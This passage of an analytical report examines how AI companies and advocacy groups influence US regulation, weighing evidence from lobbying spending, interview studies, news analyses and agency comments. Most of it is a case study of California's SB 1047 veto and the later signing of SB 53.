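Companies spend far more on lobbying than campaigners do. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action and is himself involved in the fight over regulation, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Public Citizen found that 91 of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists in 2025 were corporations or corporate trade groups. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91 lobbyists, followed by Microsoft with 63.

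Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* compares lobbying spending on AI and national security. Groups concerned with AI risk, civil rights and democracy typically spend in the low six figures a year, while a major defence or technology company may spend millions. If a typical group spends $200,000 a year, Meta spends about as much in one quarter as 30 such groups spend in a year.

But companies spend money on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In 2025, OpenAI and Google pushed for the moratorium on state AI laws while Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Anthropic has since spent more on lobbying than OpenAI. Music companies and songwriters also want limits on AI. Bloomberg Government found that the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid registered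 lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. In the 2026 congressional elections, groups favouring stronger safeguards slightly outspent those favouring faster development, according to a CNBC count cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

Not all of Anthropic's lobbying spending can be counted as support for regulation. The company also lobbies on matters such as electricity costs, and its public positions may differ from what it asks for in private. Henshall found that many technology companies sounded open to regulation in public but tended to argue for permissive or voluntary rules in private. OpenAI, Google and any other company that publicly welcomes regulation may also be doing this.

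Some of the money is spent neither supporting nor opposing regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in comments reported by PYMNTS that AI companies lobby for government support as much as against regulation. If a company spends $1 million seeking help with data centres, that money hasn't gone toward opposing a safety bill, though the contacts the company makes may be useful when one comes up.

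### Philanthropic money and access

Other critics worry that a few wealthy donors have given AI-safety groups more access to government than they would otherwise have. In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers' attention towards remote catastrophes and encourage licensing rules that would favour the leading AI companies.

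Technology companies have paid for similar access. Politico reported two months later that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Both kinds of fellows can help write bills or choose hearing witnesses. This work doesn't count as lobbying because the fellows work for the legislator, not a client.

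Lobbying totals miss much of what donors pay for, partly because US tax law limits lobbying by charities. Under the spending test that many choose, a charity may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large its budget, but it can spend far more on research and briefings. Non-profits classed as "social welfare" organisations can lobby more freely and don't have to name their donors publicly. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier, 2026) gives an example from each side. Build American AI belongs to the network around Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include OpenAI's president. Public First Action supports regulation, and Anthropic is one of its major donors.

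Good evidence shows that philanthropy has bought access, but calling its influence "outsized" implies a comparison. Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for six technology companies in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress (*Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*, 2026). A fellow inside a senator's office may well have more influence than a visiting lobbyist, but many lobbyists used to work in those offices. Hillier reports that 73 percent of Meta's in-house lobbyists once worked on Capitol Hill.

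A fellow's access also doesn't prove that the fellow changed a bill, because an office that asks for an AI fellow is probably already interested in AI. A fairer test would compare offices that got a fellow with offices that applied for one but didn't get one.

### What it means when a company lists a bill

ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, an entry in the news organisation's lobbying database, lists four AI bills. One would have banned deceptive AI content about candidates in federal elections. Another, the CREATE AI Act, would have given researchers access to shared computing power and data. The entry doesn't include OpenAI's position on either bill, though a developer could easily support the second and worry about the first.

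OpenAI publicly endorsed the CREATE AI Act in July 2024, but the bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Without the endorsement, a researcher might have counted it among the bills that failed after a technology company lobbied against them. The bill was reintroduced in the next Congress, so even a bill with a leading AI company's support can stall and return.

One of the lobbyists named in the entry, Tony Samp, had been a senior policy adviser to Martin Heinrich, the senator who sponsored the CREATE AI Act. A former adviser probably finds it easier to get a meeting, but Heinrich may not have needed persuading to support his own bill.

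The 2025 moratorium shows how misleading a simple count could be, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all have listed the same bill in the same words despite their opposing positions. To find a company's position, researchers have to look at letters, testimony and public statements. In May 2026, for example, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wrote to Connecticut's governor asking him to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill. He signed it anyway, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The letter and the signature show that CCIA opposed the bill and failed to stop it, but not whether earlier lobbying had softened it.

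### How many AI bills there are

CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12 percent. The group wants Congress to override state AI laws, so a large number helps its case.

The National Conference of State Legislatures, the legislatures' own association and a more neutral source, gives some support for the number of enactments. It reported in the summer of 2025 that 38 states had adopted or enacted around 100 AI measures. Governors kept signing bills into the autumn, so 131 enactments by November is plausible. The association's figures don't confirm the 1,134 introductions, a number that depends heavily on what counts as an AI bill.

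The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank with corporate funders, used a much narrower definition. It tracked 210 bills in 2025 that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and about 20 of them, or about 10 percent, passed. That rate is close to CCIA's, even though CCIA counted more than five times as many bills. Trackers can also count one proposal twice when it has versions in both chambers, as New York's RAISE Act did.

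POGO cites a list of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, compiled by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. The think tank classes about half as attempts to reduce harm from AI. The rest may include bills that AI companies would welcome.

The large totals are even less informative about frontier AI. CCIA's 131 enactments would include California's SB 53 but not New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, after CCIA had finished counting. Many other AI bills cover subjects such as faked images or government agencies' own use of AI, which matter much less to the companies that build the most capable models. A state could pass a dozen such laws and reject its only frontier-AI bill in the same session.

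## What interviews, news reports and consultation documents show

Spending reports and bill counts leave out the conversations in which a company asks for a change and an official agrees or refuses. Researchers have tried to learn about these conversations by interviewing people who work on AI policy, searching news articles for signs of industry influence, and analysing the comments that companies and campaigners send to government agencies.

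Most of the research covers attempts at influence and perceptions of it, so it is easy to read too much into the results. Suppose a company asks a Senate office to drop an audit requirement from a bill, and people who follow the bill say the company has great influence there. The request is an attempt at influence, and the observers' remarks show that they perceive influence. Even if the requirement then disappears, the senator may have dropped it for another reason, such as winning over a committee chair.

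### What policy experts told interviewers

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer. The others were with academics, researchers, grantmakers, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, including four at European organisations. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industry might influence policy, asked for additions, and asked which mattered most for AI.

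| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews naming it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and other direct contact | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
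| Status | Policymakers' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists and news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting official work | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Companies can shape the agenda long before anyone drafts a bill. Experts described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or hosting workshops on which harms from AI deserve attention. Companies also publish voluntary safety policies, which some experts thought could become the template for later laws. The former congressional staffer said companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone who disagrees with them. An expert at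 a technical research organisation thought an apparent industry consensus had the most influence, because governments often defer to it. Trade associations can help create the appearance of consensus.

These sources mostly describe what companies tried and how well experts thought it worked. For example, a European think-tank researcher described attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model would count as advanced. Another expert recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to work for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This is reasonable evidence that Microsoft had access, but it doesn't show that the company influenced any clause in a bill.

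Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and duties that fall on businesses using a model but not on its developer. Some feared that regulation would serve certain goals and neglect others, or that agencies would enforce it unevenly.

Only three interviews covered the use of AI regulation to hold back competitors, the main worry in the "bootleggers and Baptists" account. Two experts doubted that the account applied. One thought developers had not yet had enough commercial success to care about protecting it, and the other pointed out that billion-dollar training runs already keep newcomers out. The former staffer did think that large companies might want laws based on their existing practices, which would cost them little and force rivals to catch up.

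Most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were concerned about how much influence companies had. The experts named 14 different goals that regulation should serve, and people who disagree about the goals will disagree about which outcomes count as capture.

The numbers in the table depend on whom the researchers asked and how. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, and they found some interviewees through personal referrals. The experts also chose from a prepared list. More of them chose agenda-setting (15) than donations (4), but this does not show that agenda-setting changed more policies. The interviews took place before AI companies and investors began putting large sums into super PACs, so donations might well rank higher today.

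### Interviews with industry and Congress

Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025) interviewed technology leaders, members of Congress and congressional staff for *Governance at a Crossroads*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper. They also analysed 150 AI bills from the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), classifying them by subject and examining their sponsors, committees and progress. They looked for points on which legislators and industry already agreed.

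Carvão and colleagues use this material to argue for "dynamic governance", in which government and industry would set standards together and a market of private auditors would check whether companies met them. The proposal includes safeguards against capture of the partnership.

Agreement between a legislator and a chief executive isn't evidence that the company influenced the legislator. If both favour outside audits, the company may have persuaded the legislator, or a safety group may have persuaded them both. A bill's subject, sponsor and progress also don't show who asked for a particular clause.

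The researchers' careers may have affected the interviews. Carvão is a former IBM executive who now invests in start-ups, and Ancheva worked for one of the European Parliament's leading negotiators on the AI Act. Their backgrounds probably helped them get interviews, but perhaps with people who were already comfortable with cooperation between government and industry. Interviewees also have reasons to slant their answers. Few legislators want to admit that a lobbyist changed their mind, while campaigners against corporate power have good reason to emphasise lobbyists' influence.

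### What reaches the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of industry influence in 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, covering the final AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from the researchers' own collection of articles about capture. Two people read each article and looked for 27 mechanisms, grouped into five categories.

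| Category | What it includes | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions, economic threats against governments | Lobbying: 10 of the 25 collected articles, 2 of the 75 Reuters articles |
| Conflicting involvement | Moves between government and industry, officials owning stakes in companies, companies helping to write rules without a legal mandate | Moves between government and industry: 6 of the 25, 4 of the 75 |
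| Market influence | Setting standards through consortia or market dominance, recruiting small firms to oppose a policy, threatening competitors | None of its mechanisms was among the ten most common |
| Elusion of law | Ignoring or misinterpreting existing laws, moving to weaker jurisdictions, retaliation, bribery | Ignoring laws: 17 percent; misinterpreting them: 14 percent (apparently of all articles) |
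| Discourse and epistemic influence | Publicity campaigns, research funding, hype, playing down risks, governments repeating industry arguments | At least one mechanism in 55 of the 100 articles |

The ten most common mechanisms made up half of the 249 instances. All ten belonged to direct influence, elusion of law, or discourse and epistemic influence.

The Reuters figure for lobbying is surprisingly low, given that interviewees named advocacy as important in 13 of the 17 interviews in Wei and colleagues' study. One reason is that Birhane and colleagues counted private meetings separately. Another is probably that journalists can report only what they find out. A copyright lawsuit produces court documents and a summit produces speeches, but a phone call to a committee aide usually leaves no public record. News reports therefore probably overstate the public part of a lobbying campaign compared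 with the private part.

The choice of articles also affects the results. Articles collected for their relevance to capture contained about 3.2 instances each, compared with 2.3 in the Reuters sample. The researchers selected the Reuters articles for their relevance to regulation, so even those were not typical AI news. Eleven of the 75 contained no capture mechanism.

About half of the 100 articles also included an argument that Birhane and colleagues considered a justification for capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 percent of articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 percent. Another 12 percent included arguments for putting productivity or competitiveness ahead of oversight, and 7 percent included complaints about inconsistent rules. Eight articles included both the competitiveness argument and a government repeating industry's position.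 Companies may have persuaded these officials, but governments also have their own reasons to want economic growth.

### How the definition affects the count

Birhane and colleagues count attempts whether or not they succeed, while Wei and colleagues speak of capture only when industry influence leads to an outcome against the public interest. Suppose a company privately asks a senator to weaken a bill, the senator refuses, and a newspaper reports the meeting. Birhane and colleagues would count one instance, but Wei and colleagues would count none. Wei and colleagues would also count none if the senator agreed to a change that improved the bill.

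The broader definition also includes conduct that isn't directed at a new law. A company that uses copyrighted books without permission may be breaking existing law, but it hasn't influenced a legislator by doing so. Birhane and colleagues include such cases because persistent violations and weak enforcement can make a law meaningless in practice. That concern is reasonable, but including these cases means the 249 instances aren't a count of lobbying.

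The definitions were also difficult to apply. Before discussing their answers, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they had no mechanism in common. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any instance they could not agree on. One reader, for example, had classed a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government. The team removed that instance after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat.

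The study cannot compare industry with its opponents, because the researchers looked only for corporate conduct. Safety organisations and unions also hold private meetings and run publicity campaigns. Birhane and colleagues, whose lab is funded by foundations, urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. But they state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms affected regulation.

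### Who brings evidence to an agency

Public comments leave a better record than private meetings. Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them. Agencies also invite comments just to gather information. Legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material.

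Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether companies' comments on AI fit that description. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations, removed short submissions, form letters and duplicates, and analysed the remaining 2,664. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenters.

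Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, though more than individuals. For comments of the same length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, government bodies 2.2 times, civil-society organisations 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

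Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to information capture. However, counting businesses separately from their trade associations understates how much evidence industry supplies. The associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies may leave legal arguments to their associations.

Of the 779 commenters examined, 56 percent cited their own work at least once, and just 38 commenters accounted for more than half of these self-citations. The 38 were 13 civil-society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Papers that had not yet been peer reviewed made up 64 percent of businesses' self-citations, compared with 49 percent for civil-society groups and 39 percent for universities. An agency that wants independent evidence has to check the sources cited by civil-society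 groups as well as those cited by businesses.

The term "honest brokers" in the title comes from political scientist Roger Pielke, who used it for experts who widen the range of options open to policymakers, as opposed to issue advocates, who try to narrow it. Tran and colleagues describe civil-society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of sources, and businesses as issue advocates because businesses cite few kinds.

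This claim goes further than the data allow, because the researchers did not record which policies a comment endorsed or how it used its sources. A campaign group could cite 50 varied sources for a single demand, and a company could fairly describe three options without citing anything.

Citation counts also don't measure what companies withhold, such as details of training data. This was the main concern about information management among the people Wei and colleagues interviewed. A short comment with few sources could come from a company that has little to add, or from one that is withholding its most useful information.

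### Whether comments change the rules

The 40 consultations can't show how comments affected regulation, because many have not led to any. Tran and colleagues therefore turn to research on other subjects. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence on agency rules, but later studies with more data found such influence. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

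That survey measures perceived influence. Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 came closer to measuring changes in text. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this because they want a record that will stand up in court. A researcher who counted how often an agency mentioned a company's comment could therefore mistake a carefully explained rejection for influence.

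*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) examines what companies and other groups outside government wanted from the AI Act. Measuring these groups' influence would also require comparing what they wanted with successive drafts of the law.

As in Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall's EU study, success in lobbying is not the same as influence. Suppose 100 companies and 100 rights groups each make one request, and lawmakers adopt 40 of the companies' requests and 20 of the rights groups'. The companies seem twice as influential. But if 30 of their successful requests corrected drafting errors that officials would have fixed anyway, only 10 made a difference to the law. To separate success from influence, a researcher would need earlier drafts and officials' notes, preferably from before the lobbying began.

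### Expertise or capture

Companies accused of capture reply that they provide knowledge lawmakers need. Someone drafting an incident-reporting rule has to know how developers detect incidents, and the developers' engineers can best explain this. In the articles that Birhane and colleagues read, companies argued that they "are better placed to uncover problems" and that some of the regulators' demands were unrealistic. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that badly designed rules are also bad for business. A company may therefore sincerely want to help make a rule workable.

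Wei and colleagues accept much of this argument. They consider some industry participation unavoidable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical expertise and information about what companies are doing. Birhane and colleagues instead list the claim that lawmakers misunderstand technology among the narratives used to justify capture. The claim can be true even when it serves a company's interests, so calling it a narrative doesn't settle whether lawmakers should believe it.

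The low citation counts in business comments are only weak evidence against the companies' reply. An engineer's first-hand knowledge may not appear in any publication, so a useful comment could cite nothing. But an agency will find it hard to verify a claim based on a company's internal experience. The former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues described a hearing at which witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, some of them former senior officials, mixed helpful information with points that suited their employer. A legislator without independent advice would struggle to tell the two apart.

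Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government and civil society. The same former staffer said that congressional offices with more technical staff are sometimes less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation. Perhaps those staff improve bills by spotting requirements that could not work. They may also have absorbed industry's view of what is reasonable, particularly if companies help pay their salaries. Engineers with no ties to the companies could judge whether the provisions these offices dropped were workable.

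## Bills that failed and returned in US states

Researchers can sometimes trace a change in a bill to a lobbyist's request by comparing successive drafts with the letters lobbyists sent about it. California has unusually good records for this. Its legislature passed two frontier-AI bills by state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025.

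### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

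Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The opponents named in a June 2024 staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, were trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. OpenAI also opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). In his reply, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, Wiener described OpenAI's letter as asking for federal action without criticising any specific provision.

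Supporters argued that the bill would require little that was new. In a statement after the Assembly vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill would write into law what the largest AI companies had already promised voluntarily.

### The case against SB 1047

The opponents mainly objected that developers could be liable for what other people do with a model. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members on behalf of a business coalition, gave the example of a third party who trains a released model further on data about chemical or nuclear weapons. The coalition argued that the original developer could be liable for the result even though it never used that data. The coalition compared this to holding an engine designer responsible for every dangerous car that somebody later builds around the engine.

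Anthropic (2024) answered a similar comparison in a letter that July. It wrote that courts would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the maker cannot prevent it, but that developers can train an AI system to refuse. This argument is good for models that a company keeps on its own servers but weaker for open models, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove the training that makes it refuse.

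SB 1047 required a developer's testing procedure to assess the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. For an open model, that could mean predicting what thousands of strangers might do over many years. A cautious company might decide the legal risk was too high and stop releasing its best models openly. The coalition said the bill would have this effect, "foreclosing" the open release of large models.

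This also explains why exempting small firms did not satisfy opponents. Few start-ups could spend $100 million on training, so almost none would have had duties under the bill. But many start-ups and academic laboratories build on models that larger companies release, and they would be worse off if those companies became more secretive. The coalition also argued that "reasonable care" offered little guidance when no developer can rule out misuse, and that checks on cloud-computing customers would drive business to foreign providers.

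The bill's defenders had answers to some of these objections. According to the June analysis, developers needed a shutdown capability only for models they controlled, so a downloaded copy would not contain a kill switch. The final text also excluded harms that a model had not caused or "materially enabled", and it held developers to a standard of reasonable care. The coalition therefore exaggerated when it claimed that developers would be "automatically liable". Its concern about open models was more serious, because nobody knew how a court would apply reasonable care to a model that its developer could no longer control.

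### What lobbyists got from the amendments

Wiener softened SB 1047 on 15 August 2024, as it left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had sent the committee's chair a list of changes it wanted in return for its support. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the amendments from the point of view of one of the bill's sponsors. Seven of Anthropic's requests can be followed through both bills.

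| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Yes, though an existing agency took over some of its powers | No dedicated regulator |
| Before any harm occurs, penalise little beyond missing, ignored or misrepresented safety plans | Partly: fines required harm or imminent danger, but the state could still seek court orders earlier | Largely yes |
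| Make the quality of a safety plan count in judging reasonable care | Yes | No reasonable-care duty |
| Drop uniform pricing rules for models and cloud computing | Yes | No such rules |
| Drop checks on cloud customers | No | No such checks |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, up from 72 hours | No | Yes, with a 24-hour limit for imminent danger |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Partly | Yes |

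The match between requests and amendments suggests that Anthropic influenced the bill, but probably less than the table implies. In June, before Anthropic's letter, Wiener promised the privacy committee that he would keep working on enforcement and whistleblower protections, so he might have made some version of those changes anyway. *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, a news report, describes the concessions as an effort to appease critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google, so several companies may have wanted the same edits. The removal of the Frontier Model Division and the pricing rules is better evidence of lobbying, because neither change was among the June promises.

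Some changes made the bill stricter. The final version required audits from 2026, two years earlier than the June version. The August amendments also required developers to publish redacted safety protocols and audit reports, and introduced penalties for auditors who misrepresented their findings.

The concessions won over few opponents. Anthropic wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. The Chamber of Commerce coalition said "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter to the Assembly's speaker, but still saw substantial problems in the bill's basic design. Because Newsom is also a Democrat, their opposition meant he could reject the bill without appearing to side only with companies.

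### Why Newsom vetoed it

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opponents, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked Newsom to veto it, and he did on 29 September. Overriding the veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

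In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

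Some of Newsom's reasoning resembles the Chamber of Commerce's case. The coalition had also complained that the bill equated size with risk and would miss cheaper, more efficient models. Both noted that California has most of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Newsom counted 32, the coalition 35). But Newsom rejected the coalition's argument for leaving regulation to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He also agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not mention open models.

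The overlap is weak evidence that lobbyists persuaded him, since the argument about model size was already public and he could have reached it independently. He had also signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, which is evidence against the idea that industry simply stopped him from regulating AI. However, those bills may have drawn less opposition from the companies that build the largest models.

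Newsom later signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If he had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it left out smaller models, he should have had the same objection to SB 53. The severity of SB 1047's duties, or the lack of a process he trusted, must have mattered more than he suggested in his veto message.

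### How the veto led to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, promised to keep pursuing AI-safety legislation in their statement *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable".

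The working group's final report, published in June 2025, called for companies to disclose how they manage risks, for an incident reporting system and for stronger whistleblower protection. It did not endorse any bill. Wiener built SB 53 around these recommendations, as he said in a press release quoted in PYMNTS's *States Revive Efforts to Pass AI Laws After 10-Year Moratorium Dies* (2025). A governor who had asked for expert advice would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed it.

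SB 53 kept the subject of SB 1047 but removed most of the provisions that would have let the state judge whether a model was safe enough.

| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations and costing over $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
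| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one that meets a duty of reasonable care | Write, follow and publish one; the company decides its standards |
| Release of a model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published transparency report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement, but the developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
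| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Risks from a company's internal use of its models | Reasonable-care duties apply | Send regular confidential summaries to the state |
| Cloud providers | Check customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No requirement |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on safety risks |
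| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or 30 percent for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing state agencies |

For a model that cost $200 million in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. But SB 1047 generally required harm or imminent danger before a company could be fined, whereas SB 53 allows a fine if a company just fails to publish its safety plan or follow it. SB 53 is therefore easier to enforce against a secretive company, but much weaker against one that publishes a poor plan.

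In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. It also wanted a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 left that out, so the final law was milder on this point than Anthropic, the leading company in favour of regulation, had requested.

### What opponents removed from SB 53

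SB 53 was stricter in the summer of 2025 than when Newsom signed it. An earlier version, included in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required independent audits from 2030 and allowed the attorney general to update the definition of a covered model. Wiener dropped the audits in one round of amendments and the attorney general's power in the next, dated 5 September.

SB 53 was amended "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The amendments dropped the audits and limited the bill's main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and dropped the requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they used only internally.

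This is the best documentary evidence in the California case that opponents changed a bill. Legislative staff recorded the reason for the cuts at the time, and the cuts came after the working group's report, so the report cannot easily explain them. The analysis doesn't specify which opponent asked for which cut, or whether Newsom's office was among those with concerns.

Opposition continued after the cuts. The Chamber of Progress argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was still vague and that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or help attackers find weaknesses. It also said the paperwork would burden start-ups, though this objection fits poorly with the $500 million revenue threshold.

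Official lists of opponents can make positions look firmer than they are. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA under "opposition". The Assembly committee recorded the same three as "oppose unless amended", so they might have accepted an amended version. A researcher who used only the Senate's list would miss that the Chamber had softened its position since 2024, when it called SB 1047 beyond repair.

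### Why SB 53 became law

The governor signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, and that decision accounts for nearly all the difference between the two outcomes. Legislators had not become keener on regulation. SB 53 received 45 votes in the Assembly, three fewer than SB 1047. The Senate approved SB 53's final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047 the year before.

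The new bill's design and Newsom's own preferences best explain the change. He had asked for rules based on evidence, and the new bill was built on his own experts' report. It also left out the earlier bill's ban on risky releases, its audits and its new regulator. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) described it as protecting the public while helping innovation to continue, both of which he had demanded in his veto message.

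The US Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state AI laws that July may have helped SB 53, because it made a new California law less likely to become void at once. In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom emphasised "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". But he had already made that argument when he vetoed SB 1047, so it cannot explain why he signed SB 53.

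Lobbying clearly affected the content of SB 53. Its effect on the bill's survival is harder to judge, because Newsom never had to decide on the version with audits and $10 million fines. If he would have signed that version, the opponents weakened a bill that would have become law anyway. If he would have vetoed it, Wiener's concessions saved the bill. Letters or emails between Newsom's staff and Wiener's from August 2025 would help settle the question.

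California is also a poor test of the prediction that bills gain from repeated attempts, since that model assumes the same bill returns each session. The sponsors' persistence mattered in that they had a new bill ready for the working group's recommendations when it finished.

Audits soon returned in legislation as well, when Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Companies could support both ideas without accepting the compulsory yearly audits in SB 1047, so OpenAI's backing doesn't show that it had changed its mind about that bill, which it opposed in 2024.

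### Which companies changed position

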